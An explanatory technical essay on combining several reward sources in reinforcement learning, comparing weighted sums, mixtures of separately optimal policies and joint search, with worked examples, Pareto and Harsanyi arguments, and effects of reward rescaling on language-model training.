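# Combining several reward sources into one policy: weighted sums, mixtures of separately optimal policies, and joint search

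## One agent, several rewards, three ways to choose a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. The standard theory assumes a single reward, but in practice an agent often has several, because it serves several people, has several goals, or is scored by several graders. The behaviour that gets the most of one reward may get little of another.

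A designer with several rewards for one agent can add them up with fixed weights and train the agent on the total. The designer can also find the best behaviour for each reward separately and pick one at random. A third option is to compare what each behaviour would earn from every reward and search for one that does well on all of them.

### Reward, policy, return

A lift controller's situation is the position of the car and the list of floors from which people have called it. Its actions are to send the car up, send it down or open the doors. Its reward might be the number of passengers it has just delivered.

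A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, when the lift is at floor 3 with calls from floors 1 and 7, its policy might be to go up with probability 0.8 and down with probability 0.2. A policy without randomness gives probability 1 to one action in each situation.

Each reward applies to a single time step, so to compare policies we need the return, which is the reward a policy can expect to receive over time. In a task with no end, the total may be infinite, so researchers use one of two conventions. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines the return as the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number below 1, so that later rewards count for less. *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000) uses the long-run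 average reward per step. The example below works under either convention.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward is typically given once, when a grader scores the finished answer.

### Where several rewards come from

A reward source is anything that supplies its own numerical reward for the agent's behaviour. In Shelton's opening example, the sources are people, and the agent is a home entertainment system that senses who is in the room and picks a television programme. If the designer rewarded the system with the number of people paying attention, a reward of 2 would not show which two people were watching, and the system needs that information when somebody leaves. Shelton then gives every resident a dial for sending feedback. One resident may habitually turn the dial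 to numbers twice as large as another's, but this should not give that resident twice as much control over the television.

The sources can also be goals that one person holds. Lift scheduling involves a trade-off between passengers served per minute and average waiting time. Hayes and colleagues describe a dammed lake where farmers downstream want water stored for the irrigation season and people on the shore want the level kept low enough to prevent floods. They also compare two studies of a clutch that had to engage both fast and smoothly. The earlier study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining them and found better policies. In AI safety, a common pair is a task and a limit on side effects. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert use "make money" and "avoid negative impacts on my environment" in *A brief review of the reasons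 multi-objective RL could be important*. They also suggest treating each person's preferences as a separate objective.

For current language models, most reward sources are graders. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to turn a question into a database query and give each answer three yes-or-no rewards, based on whether it has the required format, whether the query runs, and whether the query returns the right result. In their instruction-following experiments, each prompt has between five and thirteen constraints, each with its own reward. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists released models trained this way, including Kimi k1.5, whose developers added an explicitly weighted reward based on answer length to the original reward.

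Commercial tools offer the same thing as a setting. OpenAI's documentation page *Graders*, which covers a feature the company is phasing out, shows how to merge several grades into a single score. Its example checks a name and an email address and computes (name + email) / 2. The email grade is either 0 or 1, while the name grade can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A perfect name with a wrong email scores 0.5, and so does a correct email with a name graded 0. Shelton's objection to counting viewers applies here too, because you can't tell from the total which source is satisfied.

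### Claims to satisfy, or evidence to weigh

When two reward sources disagree, the disagreement can mean two different things. The rewards may be claims, where each represents a legitimate interest that the agent has to treat fairly. Or they may be evidence, where each is a fallible estimate of one true reward that nobody can observe directly.

Voting theory has long made this distinction, which Conitzer sets out in *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks*. In one view, voters have different tastes, and an election is a way to reach a compromise that most can accept. In the other, some alternative really is better, and votes are noisy estimates of which one. The second view can justify a voting rule by calculation. If there are two alternatives and each voter independently picks the better one with the same probability above one half, the alternative with more votes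 is more likely to be the better one. This argument doesn't apply if voters merely have different tastes. Conitzer adds that many real votes mix the two, because people want different things from a candidate and also differ in their guesses about whether the candidate would work hard.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) deals only with evidence about what the reward is. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from her words infers a different reward from one that learns from her choices. At least one of the systems relies on a poor model of her and infers the wrong reward with high confidence.

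Their second example shows why it matters how the rewards are interpreted. An assistant must book Alice a flight, and the options are 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 and 1 hour for $9. She has asked for the shortest flight, so the assistant infers a reward that subtracts 9 points per hour and 1 per dollar. In the past she has mostly booked cheap flights, which suggests the reverse, 1 point per hour and 9 per dollar. The sum of the two rewards subtracts 10 points for every hour and every dollar, which makes the 5-hour flight for $2 the best option. That would be a sensible compromise between two travellers who had to fly together, but here both rewards are guesses about what Alice wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to stay uncertain, treat each of the four flights as possibly her favourite, and ask her before it books.

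The two readings are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same arithmetic. An agent that gives each of two candidate rewards a 50 per cent chance of being the true one, and maximises expected reward, is maximising their equal-weight sum. An agent that gives two users equal standing may maximise the same sum, but its weights mean something different. In the first case the weights are probabilities, and a single reply from Alice can move one of them close to 1. In the second they express how much each user counts, and no amount of information about one user makes the other's wishes irrelevant.

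This ambiguity arises regularly in language-model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that the standard procedure rests on the evidence reading, in which pooling annotators' conflicting answers should recover the true signal. Critics in a growing literature object that some of the disagreement reflects real differences in values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for both annotator mistakes and real differences, since one user may welcome a detailed answer that another finds too long. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest that some annotators may have no preference at all and answer only because the task requires it. When they removed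 the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It is therefore worth checking that annotators actually have preferences before treating a reward learned from their answers as evidence.

Guaranteeing that every reward source will gain clearly makes sense when the sources are claims, but much less so when they are estimates, because there is no obligation to satisfy an estimate that turns out to be wrong.

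### Three plans and their return vectors

When an agent has several reward sources, each policy has one return per source, and the list of these returns is the policy's return vector. A single source is enough to rank any two policies by return, but with two sources, one policy can earn more from the first and less from the second, so the returns alone do not rank them. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore writes the problem as one maximisation per reward and notes that in general no single policy solves them all.

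Some policies can still be compared. If one policy is at least as good as another for every source and strictly better for at least one, nobody has a reason to prefer the other. A policy is Pareto-optimal, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no allowed policy beats it in this way.

Suppose two residents, reward sources 1 and 2, share Shelton's television. Plan A shows only what resident 1 likes best, plan B shows only what resident 2 likes best, and plan C shows films that both like nearly as much as their favorites.

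| Plan | Return to source 1 | Return to source 2 | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The achievable set contains every return vector that some allowed policy attains. Here that means the three vectors in the table and any others the agent can reach by choosing among the plans at random. All three plans are Pareto-optimal, since switching from any one to another lowers one resident's return. A fourth plan worth (7, 7) would not be Pareto-optimal, because C is better for both residents. We can therefore use Pareto optimality to discard bad plans, but not to choose among A, B and C.

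**Weighted sum.** The designer multiplies each source's reward by a fixed weight, adds the results and maximises the total as a single reward. Because expectations add, the return of the summed reward is w₁ times the return from source 1 plus w₂ times the return from source 2. With both weights at 1, the plans score 10, 10 and 16, so C is chosen. Many authors make the weights add to 1. Weights of ½ would give 5, 5 and 8, and the same choice. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* calls this method the dominant workaround in practice.

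**Mixture.** The designer first finds each source's individual optimum, the policy that maximises that source's return and ignores the others. These are A for source 1 and B for source 2. At the start of a run the agent draws one of them at random and follows it to the end. With a fair coin each source expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the return vector is (5, 5). No single run delivers that, because on any given evening one resident gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Hayes and colleagues make a related point about a daily commute: a traveller may want cost and comfort to balance over many journeys, or within each one, and the two wishes call for different approaches. Plan C never enters the draw, since it is nobody's favourite. (Averaging the action probabilities of A and B afresh in every situation is a different procedure, state-by-state mixing, and it can produce different behaviour.)

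In **joint search**, the designer keeps the sources' returns separate and looks for a policy that gives every source more than its fallback, the return it would get if no joint policy were adopted. If the fallback is the coin toss, with returns of (5, 5), plan A fails because source 2 would drop from 5 to 0, and plan B fails in the same way for source 1. Plan C qualifies because it gives each source 8, and the surplus of 3 over the mixture is the cooperative gain. The fallback is part of the method's definition, and changing it can change the answer. If resident 1 owned the television and could count on 9 without an agreement, plan C would no longer qualify.

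The numbers are invented, but a language-model experiment has produced the same pattern. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) graded long answers on grounding, which requires every sentence to have support, and coverage, which measures how much of a question's checklist the answer includes. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on different rewards. The copy trained on grounding alone scored 0.512 for grounding and 0.163 for coverage, and the copy trained on coverage alone scored 0.149 and 0.528. A third copy, trained on both rewards weighted equally, scored 0.499 and 0.457. Choosing between the first two copies by coin toss would average about 0.33 and 0.35, so the third copy is a reasonable counterpart to plan C. The resemblance is weaker on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, where the equally weighted reward gave 0.258 and 0.480 against a coin-toss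 average of roughly 0.255 and 0.440, hardly any gain in grounding. All these scores are from benchmarks run after training, and they may not match the returns that the training maximised.

In the television example, the weighted sum and joint search both choose plan C, but they use different comparisons. The weighted sum adds the two residents' numbers together and chooses C because 16 is more than 10. Joint search chooses C because 8 is more than 5 for each resident separately. The two methods might disagree if C were worth less, if one resident reported on a different scale, or if the residents expected different things from the same plan. Choosing between the methods requires knowing when and why they disagree.

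## What a weighted sum can reach, and what justifies it

With equal weights, plan C has the highest weighted sum. With weights of 9 and 1, plan A has the highest, scoring 90 against 80 for C. The shape of the achievable set determines whether every Pareto-optimal policy has some setting of the weights that picks it.

### Counting visits

The shape is hard to see from the action probabilities alone. If an agent takes some action with probability x in one situation and with probability y in the next, its return can contain the product xy, so a policy halfway between two others need not earn a return halfway between theirs. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, works instead with what is usually known as the occupancy measure. It records how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less:

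d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t)

Every such visit earns source i the reward rᵢ(s, a), so its return is

Rᵢ = Σ d(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a), summed over all situations and actions.

The same d appears in every source's return, and only the rewards differ.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is a possible d, because an agent can't leave a situation more often than it arrives there. Write p₀(s′) for the probability of starting in situation s′, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′. Then for every s′

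Σₐ d(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ × Σ d(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a).

The left side counts visits to s′. The right side counts starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere, discounted by one step. These flow constraints, together with the rule that no d(s, a) is negative, are the only conditions. Any d that meets them belongs to a real policy, which takes action a in situation s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total for that situation. (If the total is zero, the agent never gets there and can do anything.)

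A variation on one of Grand-Clément's small examples illustrates the constraints. A television starts at a menu, plays film 1 with probability x and film 2 otherwise, then returns to the menu. With γ = ½, the menu gets 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 discounted visits, because the television is there at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. Film 1 gets 2x/3 discounted visits and film 2 gets 2(1 − x)/3. The constraint for the menu holds, since 4/3 = 1 + ½ × 2/3. If resident 1 earns a reward of 1 during film 1 and resident 2 earns 1 during film 2, the return vector is (2x/3, 2(1 − x)/3), which moves along a straight line as x varies.

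Linear constraints like these enclose a polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents, such as a triangle or a cube. Returns are linear in d, so the achievable set is also a polytope. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, and every other point is a weighted average of the corners. If A, B and C are the only deterministic plans in the television example, the achievable set is the triangle with corners (10, 0), (0, 10) and (8, 8).

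The derivation assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, the agent can see which situation it is in, and it may randomise. It also assumes that all sources agree on what each action leads to; a later section drops this assumption.

### The supporting line

For two fixed weights, all return vectors with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a larger sum means a line further up and to the right. The sum is largest where the furthest line in that direction still touches the achievable set.

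If both weights are positive, any policy that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. A policy that was better for one source and no worse for the other would have a larger sum, so the first policy would not have been the maximum. This argument works for any class of policies because it doesn't depend on the shape of the set. The weights must be positive because with weights of 1 and 0, a plan worth (10, 0) ties with a plan worth (10, 3), and the agent may choose the first.

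The converse requires the achievable set to be a polytope, or at least to have no dents. Suppose a Pareto-optimal policy has return vector R. No achievable vector is better than R for both sources, so the achievable set doesn't overlap the quadrant of vectors above and to the right of R. A straight line can separate any two regions that have no dents and don't overlap, and here that line must pass through R. The weights that define the line can't be negative, because the quadrant extends without limit in both directions and a negative weight would put part of it on the wrong side. R therefore maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. With three or more sources, the same argument works with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line.

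Grand-Clément proves the slightly stronger result that, for polytopes, strictly positive weights are always enough. Because R is Pareto-optimal, it is the only achievable vector that gives every source at least what R gives it, so it has the largest total among the vectors that meet those conditions. By linear programming duality, each source's "at least" condition then has a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 such that R maximises the sum of (1 + λᵢ)Rᵢ over the whole achievable set, and each weight 1 + λᵢ is at least 1.

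Under the assumptions above, a weighted sum can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off. If the weights add up to 1, plan C is best when source 1's weight is between 0.2 and 0.8, plan A is best above 0.8, and plan B is best below 0.2. Finding the best plan for given weights is no harder than an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the usual algorithms apply.

### Ties along an edge

At a weight of exactly 0.8, plans A and C both score 8, and so does every random choice between them, including a fair coin toss worth (9, 4). The supporting line coincides with an edge of the triangle, so the weighted sum doesn't distinguish between giving source 2 nothing and giving it 8. A designer who wants (9, 4) can find weights that make it optimal, but an agent that maximises the sum need not choose it. The agent may well return a corner, because a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic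 policy among its best ones.

The problem is worse without plan C. The achievable set is then the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). With equal weights, every point on the line scores the same, and with any other weights, the best point gives 10 on the more heavily weighted source and 0 on the other. No choice of weights makes (5, 5) the only best answer. Raising the weight on source 1 from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the agent from B to A.

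### When the agent may not randomise

Some designers don't want randomized policies. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where it would be hard to explain to practitioners that a decision was partly random. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the achievable set is a set of separate points, and the argument for the converse fails.

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) illustrates this with a guinea pig in a maze. The guinea pig can reach one of four food stashes per run, and each stash has separate values for hay and carrot.

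| Location | Hay | Carrot | Best when the weight on hay is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | above 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | below 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | never |

Location 4 is Pareto-optimal among the four, since no other location offers at least as much of both foods. But no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. If w is the weight on hay and 1 − w the weight on carrot, location 4 scores 0.4 + 0.3w, which beats location 3 only if w is above 0.67 and location 1 only if w is below 0.57. An animal that likes both foods equally gets 0.55 at location 4 and 0.6 at location 3.

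If the guinea pig can randomise, it loses nothing by skipping location 4. Going to location 1 on 30 per cent of runs and to location 3 on the rest gives an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 in hay and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 in carrot, which is more of both than location 4 gives. Going to location 1 on any share of runs between 25 and 33 per cent does at least as well as location 4 on both rewards.

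The comparison changes if each run matters separately. Suppose the animal needs at least 0.4 of carrot on every run and otherwise wants as much hay as possible. The mixture is then unacceptable, because it provides no carrot on 30 per cent of runs. Location 4 is the best choice, but maximising a weighted sum does not select it.

The achievable set can also have dents when an agent can randomise but can't see or remember enough. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and can't tell the two moments apart, so it must go left with the same probability x both times. Source 1 gives a reward of 1 if both choices are left, and source 2 gives 1 if both are right. The expected return vector is (x², (1 − x)²). Raising x increases the first return and lowers the second, so every value of x is Pareto-optimal within this class of policies. But any weighted sum of the two returns is largest at x =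 0 or x = 1, so no weights make x = 0.5 optimal, where the returns are (0.25, 0.25). An agent with memory could choose left or right with equal probability and then repeat that choice, for an expected return of 0.5 from each source. A neural network of limited size also can't represent every policy, so the polytope result may not hold for the policies it can learn.

### The case against a single reward

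What weighted sums can reach is part of a wider dispute about whether a single reward can represent every goal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) argues against the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. Sutton and three co-authors later defended a similar position in *Reward is Enough*, arguing that a single reward can stand for a weighted combination of objectives.

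Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley disagree in their summary of *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a paper they wrote with others. They first object that in some environments no weights lead to the best compromise. This is correct for the maze when randomness is banned, and for the forgetful agent. In a finite, fully observed problem with randomised policies, it is correct only in the weaker sense that worse policies may have the same weighted sum as the best compromise.

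Their complaint about tuning also applies where suitable weights exist, because returns can respond very unevenly to changes in the weights, as with the jump from B to A above. In their own work on limiting side effects, they found that for some problems, tuning an agent with a single reward until it behaved safely took much more time and effort than tuning one that kept the rewards separate.

A designer can avoid weights by using a non-linear rule, such as "maximise hay, provided that carrot reaches 0.4". Such a rule is difficult to use with an agent that sees only one number. Later penalties can undo earlier gains, so it may not be clear until the end of a run whether the threshold has been met. Something outside the agent has to keep the separate totals, and the agent receives zero reward at every step until the last. Vamplew and colleagues prefer to give the agent the full list of rewards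 and the rule for combining them, and they accept that this usually takes more computation.

They also point out that human preferences change, and an agent trained on a single summed reward must learn a new policy when the weights change. A designer can accept this argument against summing the rewards too early and still use a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that weighs travel time against pollution, where the cost of pollution follows the daily price of tradable credits. Replanning the system every morning may be impossible, but planners can work out in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every price, and pick the right one each day.

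Ordinary planning stores the single best value for each action in each situation, whereas Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm stores every return vector that is best for some weights. They tested it on a grid where an agent collects two resources and risks attack on two enemy squares, and found that six policies included a best one for every choice of non-negative weights. The number can be far larger in other problems, because in the worst case every deterministic policy is best for some weights.

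Roijers and colleagues add that the weights may be impossible to state. If a new railway line might spoil a beautiful view, for example, a committee may find it much easier to choose between finished plans than to agree beforehand on what the view is worth.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The supporting line shows that weighted sums can reach good policies, but not that an agent should use one. The best-known argument that it should comes from economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi revived an idea that many economists had abandoned, that a society's welfare is the sum of its members' utilities. Critics had persuaded these economists that nobody could measure or compare utilities by intuition, and welfare had come to mean any function a person chose according to their own values. Harsanyi instead derived the sum from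 assumptions about rational choice.

Segal, in *randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, reduces the argument to three premises about lotteries over social outcomes. First, each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the numbers they assign to outcomes. Second, society also ranks lotteries by expected utility. Third, if nobody prefers lottery q to lottery p and at least one person prefers p to q, then society prefers p. These premises imply that society's value for a lottery is α₁ × E[u₁] + … + αₙ × E[uₙ], where E[uᵢ] is individual i's expected utility and every α is positive.

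To prove this, suppose everybody is indifferent between lotteries p and q, but society prefers p. If we add to q a tiny chance of something everybody likes, and to p an equal chance of something everybody dislikes, then everybody prefers the altered q, so society must too, however tiny the chance. But a strict preference for p would survive a small enough change, so society must be indifferent between p and q. The value society assigns to a lottery therefore depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. This dependence must be linear because society values a 50:50 chance of any two lotteries at the average of their values.

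For an agent with several reward sources, the first premise holds automatically because a return is already an expected value. The other two require the agent to maximise the expected value of a single number and never act against a unanimous preference. A designer who accepts them must make that number a weighted sum of the returns, which rules out alternatives such as multiplying the returns or looking only at the smallest one.

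Harsanyi's premises establish that the weights exist but don't determine their values. Weights of 9 and 1, which give resident 1 plan A and resident 2 nothing, satisfy all three premises, just as equal weights do. A weight also means little by itself, because each individual's utility can be measured in any unit (see the next section).

### Starting without a single goal

An agent that doesn't already maximise the expected value of one number can reject Harsanyi's premise about society. *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a version of his theorem without that premise and credits it to Stuart Armstrong. It applies to someone with several competing values, such as their own welfare, their family's, and that of all mammals. It requires only that, for any two policies and any probability, there is a third policy whose expected result on every value is the corresponding weighted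 average of theirs. Someone who can commit to choosing randomly between the two policies meets this requirement. Any Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum of the values with non-negative weights, by the supporting-line argument. Someone whose current policy is not Pareto-optimal could therefore adopt suitable weights and get more of some values without getting less of any other.

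A commenter on the post objects that this justifies describing each Pareto-optimal choice by some weights, but not using one fixed set of weights to decide, because a sensible rule may correspond to different weights on different menus of options. Suppose the residents can have (10, 0) or (0, 4) on some evenings and (4, 0) or (0, 10) on others, and can always toss a biased coin to choose. A rule that equalises their expected returns gives each of them about 2.86 on both kinds of evening. For the two options to tie under a weighted sum, the weights must be in the ratio 2:5 on the first kind of evening and 5:2 on the second, so no single pair of weights works for both.

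The reply is that the residents should choose a rule before they know what kind of evening it is. If both kinds are equally common, fixed equal weights give everything to resident 1 on the first kind and everything to resident 2 on the second, so each averages 5, far better than 2.86. The reply works in this case, but it depends on the residents' beliefs about the future. If the first kind comes up nine times out of ten, equal weights give average returns of 9 and 1, and resident 2 would have good reason to ask for other weights. The commenter makes the same general point that different expectations lead to different weights, so the theorem doesn't turn a bargaining rule into a fixed sum.

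### The kidney and the coin

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise about society in 1967. In Segal's version of his example, two people need a kidney and there is only one. Most people think tossing a coin would be better than simply giving it to person 1. A weighted sum can't make the coin toss the single best option. Giving the kidney to person 1 scores w₁ and the coin toss scores (w₁ + w₂)/2, so the toss is better only if w₂ is larger, and then giving the kidney to person 2 is better still. With equal weights all three options tie, as on the line between A and B when plan C is missing.

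*Fairness and risk attitudes* lays the example out by state. If the coin lands one way, person 1 gets the kidney under both policies. If it lands the other way, person 2 gets it under the fair policy and person 1 under the unfair one. A society that cares equally about the two people finds the policies equally good in each state, so ranking by expected value makes them equally good overall. Anyone who thinks the toss is better must reject that last step. Even the very weak versions of fairness in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* contradict the independence axiom, the part of expected-utility theory that justifies the step.

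Harsanyi replied that the axiom applies to social decisions just as it does to personal ones, and that treating artificial randomness as morally valuable would recommend very strange policies. Once the coin has landed in favour of person 1, the planner can either give person 1 the kidney or toss again, and a planner who always prefers tossing to giving will never hand it over. One answer is that person 2 has already had a fair chance, but this makes the value of an outcome depend on how it came about.

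A defender of the weighted sum can accept that too, by counting unfair treatment as a harm to the person who suffers it. The sum then recommends the coin toss. *Fairness and risk attitudes* grants that there is some truth in this, but leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether it can be done without contradiction. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the redescription would mean including in its state whether a toss has taken place and rewarding it accordingly. The designer could do this, but would have to decide how much a fair chance is worth, which the theorem doesn't determine. A simpler remedy is to toss a coin whenever options have the same weighted sum. This doesn't reduce the weighted reward, but it covers only exact ties.

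### When the weights are probabilities

The discussion so far treats the rewards as claims. If they are instead evidence about one unknown reward, the weighted sum is the expected reward. Suppose the agent gives probability pₖ to candidate reward rₖ. Its expected return is Σₖ pₖ × Σ d(s, a) × rₖ(s, a). Reordering the sums gives Σ d(s, a) × (Σₖ pₖ × rₖ(s, a)), the return from a single reward that averages the candidates by probability. The candidate rewards still need a common scale.

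The sum in this form leaves out what the agent might learn. Suppose only one of the two residents' rewards is the true one, and each is equally likely. Plan C then has an expected return of 8, against 5 for A or B. If the agent can ask which reward is true, it can choose the best plan for that reward and get 10. An agent that adds the rewards and starts work without asking would choose C and expect only 8.

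The probabilities are harder to get when the sources contradict each other. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies, for each candidate, the probabilities that each piece of evidence would have if that candidate were true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show why this fails when a source relies on a poor model of the person. Suppose Alice says she wants toast but usually eats cake, and her favourite could also be pasta. Her words have probability 0.95 if her favourite is toast, 0.05 if it is pasta, and 0.0001 if it is cake. Her past choices have the same probabilities with cake and toast swapped. Multiplying gives about 0.0001 for toast and for cake and 0.0025 for pasta. An agent that started with no opinion would end up about 93 per cent sure that Alice wants pasta, although each source alone makes pasta unlikely.

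Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect plain addition of rewards with Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that each utility function is correct. Here at least one is wrong, so addition doesn't solve the problem. They propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which combines behaviours instead of numbers. MIRD draws a random number b between 0 and 1, then simulates a set of runs. In each run, the agent pursues reward 1 with probability b and reward 2 otherwise. MIRD then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, to find one reward that explains the whole set. Repeating these steps many times produces a spread of candidate rewards.

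An agent that pursues any one of these candidates behaves, on average, like some mixture of the agents that pursue reward 1 and reward 2. (The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features of the situation, such as the number of cakes, and that agents choose with a little noise.) Whatever the true reward is, the agent therefore earns at least as much of it as the worse of those two agents would.

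The tests used a toy kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. The agent avoids steps that would prevent it from doing well under the candidate rewards. In one test, the first reward gave 3 for cake and the second gave 3 for toast, while both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. A variant called MIRD-IF also considers rewards that take each feature's value from either source, including one that gives value only to pasta, so its agent left the flour unused. The better choice depends on how much one trusts the sources where they agree.

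Another test checked whether a reward with larger numbers would dominate the other. One source gave toast a reward of 1, and the other gave cake a reward between 0.01 and 0.7. An equal-weight sum would favour toast at every setting, though the sensible course is to make dough and wait. MIRD and MIRD-IF favoured toast less often than the five other methods compared, but their agents occasionally did nothing.

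MIRD's caution can lower the agent's score in the television example. An agent that pursues reward 1 always plays A, and one that pursues reward 2 always plays B, so the simulated runs never contain C. A reward inferred from those runs gives the agent little reason to choose C, although both original rewards score it at 8. If one of the two rewards is right, a coin toss between A and B scores 3 points less on average than C. If both are wrong about C, it might be worse than either A or B, and MIRD guards against that.

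## How rescaling one reward changes the weighted-sum policy

Multiplying resident 2's reward by a positive constant c changes the weighted sum but not resident 2's ranking of the plans, which is still B, then C, then A. Since w₁R₁ + w₂(cR₂) = w₁R₁ + (cw₂)R₂, rescaling a reward by c has the same effect as multiplying its weight by c.

With equal weights, plan A scores 10, plan B scores 10c and plan C scores 8 + 8c. C beats A if c is above 1/4, and it beats B if c is below 4.

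| c | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 9.6 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 16 | C |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 32 | C |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 48 | B |

Tripling resident 2's reward makes no difference to what the television shows. Multiplying it by five takes resident 1's return from 8 to 0.

### More weight never means a lower return

Resident 2 gains from the larger factor, and this holds in general. Keep source 1's weight at 1 and raise source 2's weight from w to w′. Let R be the return vector of the agent's policy before the change and R′ the return vector after it. Each policy is the best one for its own weights, so

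R₁ + wR₂ ≥ R₁′ + wR₂′

R₁′ + w′R₂′ ≥ R₁ + w′R₂.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling R₁ and R₁′ leaves (w′ − w)(R₂′ − R₂) ≥ 0. Since w′ is larger than w, R₂′ is at least as large as R₂. The proof compares only two policies, so it works for an achievable set of any shape.

With more than two sources, the weighted sum of all the others replaces R₁. The first line then shows that this sum can't increase, although the reward from an individual source similar to source 2 may well increase. The proof also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each set of weights, so the rule can fail if training stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

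### Adding a constant

Adding a constant b to a source's reward at every step usually doesn't change how policies rank, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. That amount is bT in a run of T steps, or b(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) with discounting. In a discounted task with no end, it is b/(1 − γ).

Adding a constant to one reward at every step can change the chosen policy when the policy controls how long a run lasts. Suppose plan A takes 20 steps while B and C take 10, and the designer adds 1 per step to resident 2's reward. Plan A is now worth (10, 20), B is worth (0, 20) and C is worth (8, 18). The totals are 30, 20 and 26, so the agent switches from C to A. Resident 2's ranking has changed too, since A now scores higher than C. In a task of variable length, a positive constant per step also rewards longer runs, and a negative one rewards shorter runs.

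Adding a constant to the reward once per run doesn't change the best policy, however long the run is. If a grader scores each finished answer from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the language model's best policy is the same, but adding a point for every token would favour long answers.

The same distinction matters for rewards learned from comparisons. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns one reward from several experts of unknown reliability. It recovers the reward only up to an additive constant and treats the constant as harmless, because the model uses only differences in reward between runs. But if the experts compare clips of equal length, their answers can't determine a constant added at every step. Anyone using the reward in a task whose length can vary has to choose that constant first.

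### Rewards without a common unit

Most rewards have no natural unit, which makes the choice of multiplier matter more. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, for instance, come from each person's preferences between lotteries. These preferences determine the ratios between one person's utility differences, for example that going from tea to coffee matters twice as much as going from water to tea, but not how those differences compare with another person's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that, given only the utility functions, it is meaningless to claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

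Asking people for numerical scores doesn't solve the problem. *PEBS* (2026) observes that when annotators score answers from 0 to 100, some squeeze their scores together, some spread them out, and some start from a different baseline. Fitting a single model to everybody's scores mixes these habits up with opinions about the answers. The classical remedy is partial pooling, which estimates a separate scale for each annotator and pulls the estimate towards the group's when there is little data.

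Many reward models learn from comparisons instead, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

A reward gap of 1 corresponds to choosing the higher-reward option about 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2.9 to about 95 per cent. The size of the fitted gap therefore measures how predictable a person's answers are. If resident 1 picks the film they like better 73 per cent of the time and resident 2 does so 95 per cent, the fitted gap is nearly three times as large for resident 2. Resident 2 may care more about the choice, or may just have read the instructions more carefully.

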